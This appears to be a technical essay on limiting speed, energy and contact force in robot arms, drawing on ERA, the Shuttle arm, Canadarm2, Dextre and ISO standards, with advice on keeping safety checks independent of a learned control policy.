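An engineer shouldn't simply copy ERA's 4 J. Bos and Bosman do not derive it from injury data, and it is higher than current limits for contact between robots and people. The usual source for those is ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the reasoning behind its limits:

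1. Researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force F at which pain began.
2. The specification treats the tissue as a spring with stiffness k, which stores U = F²/(2k) when the force reaches F.
3. If the person can recoil, only part of the robot's energy goes into the tissue. For a robot of effective mass m_R and a body part of effective mass m_H, that part is ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).
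4. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed, v_max = F/√(kμ).

For example, *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) lists a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg for the chest. With these values, the tissue stores 0.39 J at the pain threshold. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the permitted force, which quadruples the energy to about 1.6 J. A 5 kg arm could therefore be moving at up to 0.84 m/s when it hits a chest that is free to recoil. If the chest is trapped against a wall, it can't recoil and the contact may last longer, so the 0.39 J limit applies and the maximum speed falls to 0.40 m/s.

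Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, compiled energy limits for different body parts and tool shapes. The table converts some of them into speeds for the 5 kg arm, using the simpler E = ½mv² and ignoring recoil:

| Limit | Energy | Speed of a 5 kg arm | Travel in half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA in free motion | 4.0 J | 1.26 m/s | 63 cm |
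| Chest, blunt contact | 1.6 J | 0.80 m/s | 40 cm |
| Hand, blunt contact | 0.49 J | 0.44 m/s | 22 cm |
| Face, blunt contact | 0.11 J | 0.21 m/s | 10 cm |
| Trapped body part, sharp edge | 0.02 J | 0.09 m/s | 4 cm |

If a robot can't detect which body part it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for a collision with the face. For a Franka Panda, a common research arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate a worst-case speed limit of 0.15 m/s if the person can move away and 0.10 m/s if they might be trapped. ERA's top speed is also 0.10 m/s.

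These limits are based on pain thresholds, which are below injury thresholds, so they are cautious for blunt contact. Their main weakness is that they depend on the shape of whatever touches the person, so a limit set for blunt contact doesn't protect against a knife in the gripper.

### Effective mass and joint speed

A gearbox with ratio N multiplies the motor's rotational inertia by N², as seen from the joint's output. Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026) find in *AthenaZero* that this more than doubles the effective mass of highly geared arms. An engineer who counted only the mass of the links would set such an arm's speed limit at least 40% too high.

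Morgan and colleagues also hit two arms with a pendulum and measured how fast each recoiled. A Franka Research 3 had an effective mass of 3.3 kg, compared with 0.83 kg for AthenaZero, which they built with low gear ratios to reduce inertia. With a quarter of the effective mass, AthenaZero can move twice as fast for the same kinetic energy. But low mass doesn't limit energy by itself. AthenaZero can throw a tennis ball at 30.8 m/s, and if its hand moved that fast with the measured effective mass, it would have about 390 J of kinetic energy.

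The payload also affects the speed limit. A 5 kg arm reaches 4 J at 1.26 m/s when empty, but at 1.0 m/s when carrying a 3 kg object. ERA's operators know their payloads in advance, but a robot with a learned policy may pick up objects of unknown mass. A fixed speed limit should therefore assume the heaviest object the arm can lift.

The last step is to turn the tip speed into joint speeds. If joint i turns at ω_i and the tip can be at most r_i away from it, then

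v_tip ≤ r₁|ω₁| + r₂|ω₂| + … + r_n|ω_n|

If the joint limits keep this sum below v_max, the tip stays below v_max in every posture, and each joint only has to check its own speed.

In simulations of a seven-joint arm, *Energy Tank-based Control Framework* finds that limiting only the tip speed does not bound the kinetic energy, because the arm's links can move while the tip hardly does. Joint speed limits can bound it if the engineer also checks the energy of the whole arm in the posture where that energy is highest. However, the arm then moves more slowly than necessary in every other posture.

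### What the limits cost in task speed

Until recently, low speed limits would have had little effect on many learned policies because they were already slow. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) attributes this slowness partly to the training data, since people move much more slowly when they operate a robot remotely and the policy copies their pace. The paper reports robot speeds approaching those of a person doing the task in a similar way.

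In *ALOHA Lightning*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people demonstrate tasks by guiding the robot's arms by hand instead of operating them remotely. Their policy inserts a battery into a remote control in 5.70 s, compared with 17.87 s for a policy trained on remotely operated demonstrations. *RePace* (2026) speeds up the demonstrations instead. On a Franka Research 3, it cut the average time for stacking cups from 41.6 to 21.4 s, with one fewer success in 32 trials.

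These papers give task times but not tip speeds, so the arms' kinetic energies can only be estimated. If an arm follows the same path in half the time, its kinetic energy quadruples. The faster battery insertion would involve almost ten times the energy of the slower one if the arms and paths were identical.

A speed cap based on the face would make such robots much slower. Yao and colleagues' robot pulls a tray closer and moves a cup, a bowl, a spoon and a plate onto it in 6.81 s. At 0.15 m/s, the tip of each arm could travel about 1 m in that time.

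Smoother motion recovers some of the lost speed because the limit applies to the peak, not the average. In simulations, *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) compared a policy running at 2.4 times the normal speed with one that had simply been sped up 2.5 times. The first had a 24% lower peak speed, and so about 42% less peak energy for the same effective mass.

A robot can complete more of its motion if it tracks where people are. Thumm and colleagues recorded people working at a table and simulated a robot moving in the same space. With a fixed speed cap of 0.25 m/s, the robot completed 38.5% of the motion it would have completed without restrictions. Stopping whenever a person came within 1.17 m of its base reduced this to 6.8%. Their method predicts possible contacts and slows the robot only as much as the body part and type of contact require. With it, the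 robot completed 92.6%.

That result depends on a motion-tracking system with a known maximum error and delay. If the tracking fails, the robot can no longer detect whether it might hit a hand or a face, so it must stay within the speed limit for a face.

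## Placing the checks and keeping them independent of the controller

A circuit or program has to enforce the chosen speed or energy limit. This check can be in the motor drive, a joint processor, the arm's main computer or a separate device outside the arm.

| Place | What it can measure | Typical reaction time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor drive | Motor current, sometimes motor speed | Under a millisecond to a few milliseconds | No data on posture, payload or task |
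| Joint processor | Angle and speed of one joint | A few to tens of milliseconds | Often shares a processor with the joint's own controller |
| Arm computer | All joint angles, tip position, planned path | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Often the same computer that generates the commands |
| Outside device | People and objects near the arm | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | No data on faults inside a joint |

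Most robots need checks in more than one of these places and a stop signal that connects them. The joint controllers in ESA's *CIRCUS* include a driver for a safety chain, a circuit that runs through several devices so that any of them can open it and stop the robot. When engineers adapted the controllers to an industrial arm on the ground, they made the chain extendable and added an emergency stop button.

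### The Shuttle arm

The six joints of the Space Shuttle's arm, the original Canadarm, contained amplifiers, sensors and self-test circuits, but much of the checking took place inside the Shuttle. NASA's *PDRS Malfunction Workbook* (1988), a training manual for the arm, describes how the Shuttle's main computer calculated a speed for each joint. An interface unit in the cabin passed these commands to the arm and collected its data.

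The main computer also ran the most important runaway check, the consistency check, which had two parts:

- The envelope check compared each motor's measured speed with a band around the commanded speed. It tripped if the speed stayed outside the band for four computing cycles in a row.
- The tachometer data check added up the measured motor speed over time and compared the total with the change in the joint's measured angle. It tripped if the two drifted too far apart.

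The second part was necessary because a faulty speed sensor could cause a runaway and also keep the first part from detecting it. If the sensor reads too low, the joint speeds up until the reading matches the command, so the envelope check passes. But the joint's angle changes faster than the speed readings imply.

When either part tripped, the interface unit stopped the whole arm at once by applying the brakes in all six joints through dedicated wiring. In ERA, a failed joint stops itself first and the other joints stop later.

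The disadvantage was delay. With an 80-millisecond computing cycle, a motor had to malfunction for about a third of a second before the envelope check tripped. Jorgensen and Bains write in *SRMS History, Evolution and Lessons Learned* that choosing the width of the band took considerable analysis, because the check had to stop a runaway joint within two feet (61 cm) without tripping on the normal swings in motor speed that follow a new command. No joint ran away with unlimited current in the arm's 30 years of service, so flight experience shows little about how well the check would have handled such a failure.

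The same delay would make the check useless on a light, strong arm. The 5 kg arm from the previous section, pushing with 100 N, would reach 6.4 m/s in 0.32 s. By the time the check tripped, the arm would have travelled about 1 m and gained roughly 100 J of kinetic energy.

The consistency check also depended on the computer it was checking. If that computer stopped sending valid data, a watchdog in the interface unit commanded zero speed to every joint after about a quarter of a second. But if the computer calculated a wrong speed, the permitted band moved with the wrong command and the check did not trip. The workbook makes the operator ultimately responsible for avoiding collisions, but it also reports simulations in which the worst failures moved the arm's tip many feet after the operator noticed and reacted.

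### Canadarm2

Canadarm2's designers moved more of the electronics into the arm. *The Mobile Servicing System* (Jones, Agarwal and Hayes, 1989), published 12 years before launch, describes the design. Each of the seven joints has its own electronics unit to control the motor. These units and the arm's computer all have backups. The designers intended the arm to keep working after one failure and to remain safe after a second.

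The joints produce up to 3,600 Nm at stall, more than five times the 650 Nm of ERA's joints. With the arm fully stretched, that is enough to push with about 210 N at the tip. The torque comes from a motor that produces only 2 Nm, through a 1:1,840 gearbox.

Each motor's brake slips at 1.2 Nm, so a single brake could not hold a motor still running at full torque. A check on a joint like this has to both cut the motor current and apply the brake, even if the processor is still commanding torque.

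Jones and colleagues give Canadarm2 a worst-case stopping distance of 600 mm after a joint runaway, almost the same as the Shuttle arm's two feet, even though Canadarm2 has control electronics in every joint. The two figures may assume different speeds and payloads, so we can't use them to determine how much moving the electronics into the joints helped, but they do show that local electronics don't guarantee a short stop. The 1989 figures may also be out of date, since the paper gives the arm a mass of 936 kg and the finished arm's mass is nearly 1,500 kg.

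### What motor current revealed in May 2026

On 27 May 2026, one of Canadarm2's wrist joints malfunctioned during normal work. The arm drew elevated motor current and did not move as expected, according to NASA's *Astronauts Repair Canadarm2 Robotic Arm and Complete Spacewalk*. NASA does not report that an automatic limit tripped. Spaceflight Now's *Astronauts ‘operate’ on space station’s broken robot arm* (2026) says that flight controllers in Houston noticed the problem, and that NASA and the Canadian Space Agency reviewed the arm's data in detail and concluded that the joint had failed. Two astronauts replaced the 91 kg joint during a spacewalk on 30 June.

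The relation between current and torque given for ERA's torque check implies that the current rises if the joint pushes harder against something, if friction increases, or if the drive feeds the motor windings at the wrong moment. Current alone can't distinguish these causes, so a jammed gear and a trapped person can produce the same reading.

Comparing current with motion narrows down the possibilities:

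| Motor current | Joint motion | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| High | Less than commanded | Jam, high friction, obstacle, badly timed motor current |
| High | More than commanded | Runaway |
| Low | Less than commanded | Lost motor power, broken winding |
| Low | More than commanded | Load pushing a loose joint |

NASA's description does not specify whether the joint moved too little, too much or not at all. Howell (2026), in *The critical robot arm on the ISS isn't working properly*, writes that the part "seized up", which would fit the first row, but the NASA statement quoted in the article does not use those words. Examining the joint may show what happened. Boucher (2026), in *Weekly ISS update*, reported on 23 November that an astronaut had packed it into a cargo ship for analysis on Earth.

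The incident is a reason for engineers to record motor current as well as use it to trip a breaker. A worn joint can draw more current than usual and still stay far below a threshold meant to catch runaways. A second, lower threshold could alert a person without stopping the robot. On a robot with a learned policy, ordinary contact with objects also changes the current, so a fair comparison needs a reference movement that the robot repeats in free air.

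### Safety functions in industrial drives

Builders of robots on the ground can buy some of these checks ready-made. Many industrial motor drives include safety functions that an outside body has certified. The international standard IEC 61800-5-2 defines them, including:

- Safe torque off: the drive stops supplying power that could make the motor produce torque.
- Safe stop 1: the drive slows the motor first and then switches to safe torque off.
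- Safely-limited speed: the drive prevents the motor from exceeding a set speed.
- Safely-limited torque: the drive prevents the motor from exceeding a set torque.
- Safe brake control: the drive controls the brake through a monitored output.

Drives usually implement safe torque off by blocking the signals that switch the motor's power transistors, often through two separate channels. Once those signals are blocked, torque commands from a frozen processor have no effect. Safe torque off does not hold a limb up, so an arm on Earth also needs brakes.

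Safely-limited speed compares the motor's speed with a fixed limit, whereas ERA's velocity tracking error check compares it with the setpoint. If a learned policy commands an excessive joint speed, the drive can therefore detect it even when the motor follows the command perfectly. The limit applies to one motor, so the engineer still has to work out which joint speeds keep the whole arm within its energy limit.

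Another standard, ISO 13849, grades the reliability of safety functions on five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed. At level d, this hourly probability is between one in ten million and one in a million, and at level e it is ten times lower. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, set level d as its default, along with a structure in which no single fault disables the function.

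These probabilities are small for one robot but add up across a fleet. If 10,000 robots each run for 5,000 hours a year, a level d function will fail dangerously between 5 and 50 times a year. Most of these failures will injure nobody, because the robot would also have to make a dangerous motion before someone discovers the fault.

The ISO 10218 default covers only one failure, so a level d rating doesn't show that a robot would meet ERA's two-failure rule.

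A rating also doesn't cover the choice of limit. A level e speed function set to 2 m/s will very reliably enforce that limit, even if 2 m/s is too fast to be safe.

### Why two channels can fail together

Redundancy helps less than it seems to if the copies share a weakness. Suppose each of two channels has a probability p of failing during some period, and a fraction β of those failures has a cause that disables both. The probability of losing both channels is then roughly

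P = βp + (1 − β)²p²

With p = 0.001 and fully independent channels, both fail once in a million such periods. If only 2% of the failures have a shared cause, both fail about 21 times in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared causes, so removing them would reduce it much more than making each channel twice as reliable, which would only about halve it.

ISO 13849 deals with common-cause failures through a scored checklist. A design with redundant channels must score at least 65 out of 100 points for measures such as separate wiring, different technologies, protection against overvoltage, and resistance to heat and vibration. The checklist encourages good practice, but a passing score can't prove that two channels are independent.

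NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2023) notes that the agency's requirements for crewed spacecraft offer little guidance on designing the electronics. So engineers have to trace each part that the controller and the check share, and work out whether one fault in it could both cause a dangerous motion and disable the check.

### Testing independence item by item

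The most obvious part that a controller and its check can share is the processor, as ERA's velocity control and its check do. If a learned policy and its speed check have to share a computer, an operating system that gives each program its own memory and a guaranteed share of processing time reduces the risk. Jaekel's *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence to Achieve a Robust Architecture for Future Robotic Spacecraft* uses this method to keep robot control, fault management and other functions apart on a single computer. The separation keeps many software errors from spreading, but a failed chip or power supply still stops everything on that computer, so a check that has to survive such a failure needs separate hardware.

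Two processors don't help much if both read the same faulty sensor. One solution, used in the Shuttle arm's tachometer data check, is to compare two sensors that measure the same motion in different ways. An engineer can test such a check by replacing one sensor's reading with a false value and confirming that the robot still stops.

A check's power supply is easier to overlook. On the Shuttle arm, one power unit supplied the electronics of three joints and another supplied the other three. Each unit had a circuit to report its own faults, but most serious faults shut the unit down, leaving no power to send the report to the cabin. The interface unit could still detect the failure because the arm was supposed to return every command unchanged. If the returned data did not match, the interface unit stopped the arm. Similarly, a robot should stop whenever one of its checks loses power or its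 signal.

A timing check can fail if it shares a clock with the processor it monitors. If that clock runs at half speed, a check that should run 300 times a second runs only 150 times. A watchdog that counts the same clock's ticks also waits twice as long, so it may miss the slowdown. The Shuttle's interface unit had a circuit that raised an alarm if a timing pulse was missing for two cycles in a row. A watchdog with its own oscillator can also detect a clock that slows without stopping.

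The data link between a check and the motor matters as much as the check. The Shuttle's interface unit normally sent stop commands over the same data bus as its speed commands. If the bus or the unit had a fault, a separate wire could set every joint's speed command to zero directly. Both methods needed the joints' speed control to work. Under NASA's flight rules, operators were therefore to use the brakes in an emergency. If the brakes failed, the workbook procedure was to switch off the arm's power.

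A check that runs on separate hardware can still share code with the controller, or data such as a limb length or payload mass. A learned fault detector trained on the same recordings as the policy raises a similar problem, since both may handle the same unfamiliar situation badly. An engineer should therefore list shared libraries, configuration files and training data along with shared circuits.

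### Hardware, firmware and ordinary software

How hard a limit is to bypass also depends on what enforces it. That can be firmware, which here means a small, fixed program stored in a device such as a joint processor, or ordinary software, which runs on a general-purpose computer alongside other programs.

| Enforced by | Examples | How someone could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | ERA's torque check, brake springs | Replace or rewire a part |
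| Firmware | ERA's tracking error checks, the Shuttle interface unit's watchdog | Reprogram the processor |
| Ordinary software | The Shuttle's consistency check, a speed limit in the policy's own program | Edit a program or a setting |

Hardware limits are the hardest to bypass but also the least flexible. The Shuttle arm had weaker brakes at the wrist than at the shoulder. Jorgensen and Bains explain that the wrist brakes slipped under high load, which limited the force that reached the Shuttle's structure. No software error could raise that limit. Canadarm2 couldn't use the same arrangement because either end of the arm can act as the shoulder, so every joint needs a strong brake. Jorgensen and Bains add that the arm can therefore pass high loads to its base, and operators have had to work around this.

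Firmware can be very simple. The Shuttle's watchdog was a counter that started at minus six and went up by one every 42 milliseconds. Valid data from the main computer reset the counter, and if it reached zero, the interface unit stopped the arm. An engineer can test a program this small far more thoroughly than a large application, but it still fails if its processor fails.

Ordinary software works well for checks that need the geometry of the whole arm or a model of its surroundings. It is a poor choice as the only barrier against serious injury, because an update to an unrelated program may change a check's timing or data.

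### Who can change the thresholds

A hardware check offers less protection than it appears to if software sets its threshold. Bos and Bosman state that all of ERA's joint thresholds are adjustable, but they do not say who can adjust them. If the torque threshold were raised from 300 Nm to 650 Nm, the largest torque a failure could produce, the comparator would still work but no runaway could trip it.

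The Shuttle arm's main computer had this kind of authority. Circuits in the joint amplifiers limited the motor current, but the computer sent them the limits along with the speed commands. NASA's workbook describes a legitimate use of this. When a joint neared the end of its travel, the computer commanded zero speed and raised all the current limits to their maximum, presumably so the motors could stop the arm firmly. If a learned policy ran on a computer with the same authority, one software fault could make the computer command a dangerous motion and raise the limit meant to contain it.

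Whoever controls a check can also turn it off. The Shuttle's operator could disable the consistency check from the keyboard, and the software disabled it automatically in some situations, such as while the arm was gripping a payload. The envelope check normally ran only when the motor was driving the joint, not when an outside load was driving the motor. A failed current limiter could make a runaway look like the second case and keep the check off, so the designers made the check run in either case whenever the joint reported a current limiter fault. On a robot with a learned policy, a "contact mode" with looser limits creates the same risk if the policy can select it.

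Some of Canadarm2's limits depend on its operators. Before moving the arm, astronauts verify the payload settings, choose how fast the arm responds to the hand controllers and select slower speeds for work within 1.5 m of the station's structure (Chang and Marquez, 2018, *Human-Automation Allocations for Current Robotic Space Operations*). The arm also has a "Safe" mode that stops it and blocks all commands until the operator turns the mode off. If a learned policy replaces the hand controllers, it shouldn't automatically get control of these settings too.

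Fixing every threshold permanently would avoid the problem, but robots carry different payloads and their joints wear. A practical compromise is to combine a fixed limit with an adjustable one:

L_active = min(L_fixed, L_requested)

The policy's computer can then request a lower speed limit for a heavy object, but can never raise the limit above L_fixed. A separate safety controller, or the joint itself, has to compare the requested limit with L_fixed. Changing L_fixed should require a person with physical access to the robot. The joint should also report the value it is using so that another device can check it against the approved one.

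The same separation helps with security. An intruder who takes over the policy's computer gains whatever authority that computer has. If that computer can only send motion commands and request tighter limits, the intruder can still misuse the robot, but only within the robot's action envelope.

An engineer can test whether a limit is independent of the policy by trying, from the policy's computer and in every operating mode, to raise each threshold, disable each check, clear a trip and replace the joint firmware. If any attempt succeeds, the limit isn't independent, even if a certified circuit enforces it.

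## Limiting force during contact

An arm that keeps pushing after it makes contact can break something or hurt someone, even at a speed well inside its energy limit. Runaway checks do little to prevent this, because the joint is still driving toward its setpoint with an obstacle in the way. To prevent it, the system has to measure the contact force, and the controller has to give way in response.

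### How ERA controls contact

ERA never arrives exactly where it should. Cruijssen and colleagues give its positioning accuracy as 5 mm when a camera guides the approach and 40 mm without that guidance. If the arm meets a fixed object too early, it presses with a force of roughly

F = k x

where x is the position error and k is the combined stiffness of the arm and the object. If k were 40 N/mm, an error of 5 mm would produce 200 N, ten times the 20 N that ERA's designers aimed for. The arm therefore corrects its position by touch:

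1. The end effector touches the grapple fixture, the fitting on a payload that the arm grips. According to *Some mechanical design aspects of the European Robotic Arm*, the designers shaped the end effector's leading edge so that this contact gives the torque-force sensor complete information.
2. The sensor processes its signals in its own electronics and compensates for temperature.
3. The end effector's electronics unit passes the readings to the central computer.
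4. The central computer works out how to move the end effector to relieve the load, then sends new setpoints to the joints.

The central computer sends setpoints every 50 milliseconds, and in that time the force can grow by k v Δt, where k is the stiffness, v is the approach speed and Δt is the time between setpoints. At 40 N/mm and 1 cm/s, this is 20 N, so the arm could reach its force limit between two setpoints. It has to approach more slowly or have something soft at the point of contact.

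Coil springs press ERA's three gripping hooks outwards, which gives them some softness. When a hook touches an obstacle, its spring pushes back with about 30 N. This is above the 20 N target, so brief contacts can evidently exceed the target before the arm responds. Until then, the spring limits the force without any software.

The sensor can't measure contact while it is locked. A small motor locks it by driving three cones into slotted sleeves, which stiffens the end effector, and the lock holds without power. ERA needs this stiffness when the end effector serves as the arm's shoulder, and sometimes when it carries a payload. If the arm bumped into something while the sensor was locked, it would have only its joint and path checks as protection.

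If a learned policy replaces the central computer's software, step 4 has to move into a separate contact controller between the policy and the joints. Otherwise, the protection depends on how the policy has learned to respond to force readings. The contact controller would need the force readings, the joint angles and the arm's geometry, but not camera images or knowledge of the task.

### Canadarm2 and Dextre

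The Shuttle arm had no such control. Its control software used only motor speeds and joint angles, according to Taylor and Ross's *A Comparison of the Shuttle Remote Manipulator System and the Space Station*. The arm carried strain gauges at the shoulder and wrist on early test flights, but engineers removed them once it became operational. The Canadian Space Agency says Canadarm2 has a sense of touch, which the Shuttle's Canadarm lacked.

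Canadarm2's counterpart to ERA's contact control is force-moment accommodation, in which the arm moves to relieve the load, guided by force and torque readings. The patent *Grapple fixture* describes it as an operating mode, so, like ERA's, this protection works only when the mode is active. In *Simulation of the SSRMS Dynamics for Payload Maneuvering and Berthing*, Abou-Fayssal, MacLean and Podwalski (2017) simulated the arm using this mode to attach a large power platform to the station.

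The 1989 design put a force-moment sensor at each end of the arm. Jones and colleagues give each sensor a range of up to 1,650 N and an expected accuracy of 2%. If this means 2% of the full range, a reading could be wrong by 33 N, which is more than ERA's 20 N allowance. A sensor built for such heavy loads may therefore be too coarse to protect something delicate.

Canadarm2 can also give way without any force control. In its "limp" mode, which Chang and Marquez describe as passively compliant, an outside load can push the joints along. How easily they move depends on friction. Jones and colleagues' design values include 0.1 Nm of friction at the motor, a gear ratio of 1,840 and an efficiency of 78% when the load drives the gearbox backwards. Turning a limp joint would therefore take about

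0.1 × 1,840 / 0.78 = 236 Nm

A force of 14 N can turn an unpowered joint when applied 16.8 m away, but at 2 m it takes 118 N. A folded arm can therefore resist strongly even when its motors apply no torque, so cutting motor power doesn't necessarily make a highly geared arm safe to push against.

*Lessons for Future In-Space Telerobotic Servicing from Robotic Refueling Mission* (Tomlinson, Gallagher and colleagues) reports that Dextre, the station's two-armed robot for finer work, has software that can respond when contact forces exceed a set threshold. Choosing this threshold is difficult because many tasks need force. *International Space Station Design for Dexterous Robotics* (Bullock and Anderson, 2001) describes how the robot installs an electronics box by pushing it past spring-loaded balls, which hold it loosely in place, until the threads of a bolt meet those of its mount. The force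 then rises sharply, so the operator knows that the box is in position and the bolt can be turned.

The controller has to push through resistance to get the box past the spring-loaded balls, and it can't treat every sharp rise in force as an accident, because the force also rises sharply when the task is about to succeed. The threshold for stopping has to be above the force the task needs and below the force that does damage, and for some tasks there may be little room between the two.

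### Why a joint torque limit is not a force limit

Limiting the torque of each joint is simpler than using a force sensor, but it works poorly because the relation between torque and force changes with the arm's posture.

The relation follows from conservation of power. When the joints turn at velocities q̇, the tip moves at v = J q̇. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that depends on the joint angles. Leaving out friction, gravity and acceleration, the power from the joints equals the power at the tip:

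τᵀ q̇ = Fᵀ v = Fᵀ J q̇

Since this holds for any joint velocities,

τ = Jᵀ F

For one joint pushing at right angles to a lever of length r, this becomes τ = r F. ERA's torque check has a threshold of 300 Nm in Bos and Bosman's simulations. If this refers to the joint's output, as its size suggests, the shoulder can push with the following forces before the check trips:

| Distance from the joint to the contact | Force at 300 Nm | Torque that corresponds to 20 N |
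|---|---|---|
| 9.2 m | 33 N | 184 Nm |
| 5 m | 60 N | 100 Nm |
| 1 m | 300 N | 20 Nm |

Contact can also occur away from the tip. If someone stands beside the upper limb, 1 m from the shoulder, the 300 N figure applies to them even when the arm is fully stretched.

A nearly straight arm that pushes along its own length is worse still. An arm with two 0.4 m links and an elbow limited to 20 Nm can push its hand away from the shoulder with 71 N when the elbow is bent by 90 degrees. When the elbow is bent by only 10 degrees, the same torque produces 574 N, just as a person can push hardest with nearly straight legs. When the arm is completely straight, a push along its length produces no joint torque, so torque measurements can't detect it.

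A torque limit set for the worst posture would make the arm too weak in the others. To keep the force from ERA's shoulder joint below 20 N at 1 m, the limit would have to be 20 Nm. At 9.2 m, that torque would produce only about 2 N, which would take more than half a minute to bring an 8,000 kg payload to 1 cm/s.

The alternative is to use the Jacobian to recalculate the torque limits from the desired force as the arm's posture changes. This makes far better use of the arm, but the limits then depend on joint angle readings, geometry data and a program, none of which ERA's comparator circuit needs.

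### What gravity changes

On Earth, the joints also have to carry weight. A 5 kg load held 0.8 m out from a joint requires a torque of

5 × 9.81 × 0.8 = 39 Nm

A push of 49 N at the same point requires the same torque. A torque sensor gives the same reading in both cases, so the reading alone doesn't show whether the robot is carrying a load or pressing on a person.

A fixed torque limit also permits very different forces in different directions. Suppose the joint has a limit of 45 Nm, slightly more than it needs to hold the load. Ignoring the arm's own weight, the arm can press upwards on an object with only about 7 N after supporting the load. It can press downwards with 105 N, because the load's weight adds to the motor's force.

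To detect contact, the robot therefore has to subtract the torques it expects:

τ_contact = τ_measured − τ_gravity − τ_acceleration

Calculating the second term requires the mass of every link and of the payload, and the current posture. If the robot picks up an object 1 kg heavier than its model assumes, the torque error at 0.8 m is about 8 Nm, and the robot senses a push of 10 N that isn't there. If the object is 1 kg lighter than assumed, the error can hide a real push of the same size. A robot with a learned policy faces this problem whenever it lifts an unfamiliar object.

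Moving the sensor to the wrist removes the arm's own weight from the reading, but not the weight of the hand and the load. A 5 kg load still produces 49 N, and the direction of this force relative to the sensor changes as the wrist turns.

In weightlessness, a force sensor at an arm's wrist doesn't measure the payload's weight, but it still measures the force needed to accelerate the payload. Accelerating a 3,000 kg payload at 1 cm/s², for example, produces a reading of 30 N without any contact. When the arm moves slowly near a target, the expected forces are small, so a reading above 20 N is good evidence of contact.

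Bullock and Anderson describe how gravity disturbed tests of a sliding aluminium door for the station's truss. The door should float between its rails in orbit, but in the laboratory its weight pressed it against them, and the friction raised the forces. The test robot also needed an algorithm that accounted for the door's centre of gravity. Smoother rails and steel brackets helped, but the forces were still too high, so the engineers repeated the test with the door moving vertically.

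Ground tests can also make contact look easier than it is. Tomlinson and colleagues report that misalignments and the resulting loads were often greater in orbit than on the ground. In one case, an inspection camera on a flexible tube became stuck in a bend, and feeding out more tube pushed the robot backwards. This had never happened with the stiffer industrial robot on the ground. A force threshold chosen in one setting may therefore be too high or too low in another.

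The gravity calculation puts software into the safety path. To limit the damage from an error in the calculation, an engineer can keep a fixed hardware torque limit above the largest torque the robot's work requires, and run the gravity model on a safety processor that the policy can't change. The hardware limit catches gross failures, and the model allows a tighter limit as long as its data are correct.

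Counterweights or springs in the arm can reduce the gravity torque. Dextre's training facility hangs a copy of one of the robot's arms from an overhead system to offset the arm's weight. But the suspension restricts the arm's motion, which would be a serious drawback for a robot working in a kitchen.

### Making the arm behave like a spring

Stopping the arm when the force passes a threshold is safe in many situations, but it leaves the task unfinished and may leave the arm pressing on the object. ERA and Canadarm2 instead adjust their motion while contact continues. Engineers on the ground usually do this by making the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected its tip to the commanded position:

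F = M a + D v + K x

Here x is the tip's displacement from the commanded position, v and a are the first and second time derivatives of x, and M, D and K are the mass, damping and stiffness that the engineer wants the arm to imitate.

In admittance control, the robot measures the contact force, calculates how far a spring would give under that force, and sends the result to its joints as a position or velocity command. PickNik (2024), a robotics software company, uses it to grasp satellites that are moving or slightly misaligned with the arm. The method suits arms like ERA because the joints can keep their ordinary position control.

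The weakness of admittance control is delay, which can make a controller that works well on a soft surface bounce against a stiff one. Suppose a simple controller measures the force 20 times a second and each time moves the tip back by 0.01 mm per newton. Against a contact with a stiffness of 40 N/mm, each step removes 40% of the force, so 40 N falls to 24 N and then to 14 N within a tenth of a second. Against a contact of 250 N/mm, each step moves the tip 2.5 times as far as needed, so the tip leaves the surface, returns and hits it again.

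Impedance control works the other way round. The robot measures its displacement and calculates the force that the imaginary spring would exert. The joints then produce the matching torques:

τ = Jᵀ (K (x_d − x) − D ẋ) + τ_gravity

where x_d is the commanded position and ẋ is the tip's velocity. This works best if the joints can control their torque accurately, which is hard to do from motor current because of friction in the gearbox.

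The German Aerospace Center (DLR) solved this problem by building arms with a torque sensor in every joint. The sensor sits after the gearbox, so most of the friction doesn't affect its reading. The arm can also detect contact anywhere along its length, if the contact produces a torque at one of the joints. ERA's torque-force sensor measures loads only on the end effector, so it wouldn't register a person pressed against the elbow. DLR and its partners have flown such an arm on an aircraft, during short periods of weightlessness, to check that its controller stayed stable and to measure outside forces.

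An arm with a wrist force sensor and joint torque sensors can compare their readings. If the wrist sensor measures a force F, the contact should produce joint torques of Jᵀ F. If the wrist sensor were stuck at zero, an admittance controller would keep pushing, but the joint sensors would still show the load. This mismatch doesn't prove that the wrist sensor has failed, because contact at the elbow also loads the joints and not the wrist.

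Neither method limits force by itself. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, a commanded position 10 cm below a table top produces a push of 50 N. A commanded position 1 m below it would produce 500 N if the motors were strong enough. The robot needs an additional rule that caps the spring's force:

|K (x_d − x)| ≤ F_max

For a limit of 65 N and a stiffness of 500 N/m, the controller must keep the commanded position no more than 13 cm ahead of the actual one. This limits the steady push even when the command is bad. It can't reduce the force in the first few milliseconds of a collision, when the arm's moving mass determines the force, so the robot still needs its energy limit.

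Soft parts, such as ERA's hook springs, can help limit contact force without sensors or software. *Robotic Interface Best Practices and Lessons Learned for Surface Operations* (Lambert, Visinsky and colleagues, 2026), NASA's guidance for robots on the Moon and Mars, recommends adding compliance as one way to relieve loads from misalignment. A spring works at any computing rate, but it costs the robot some precision and becomes stiff at the end of its travel.

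### Force limits for contact with people

ISO/TS 15066, the specification behind the energy limits for collisions with people, also limits the force of contact that lasts. The table shows some of these values, with the joint torque that would produce each force at two distances when gravity plays no part:

| Body part | Force limit for lasting contact | Joint torque at 0.8 m | Joint torque at 0.2 m |
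|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 52 Nm | 13 Nm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 88 Nm | 22 Nm |
| Chest | 140 N | 112 Nm | 28 Nm |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 112 Nm | 28 Nm |
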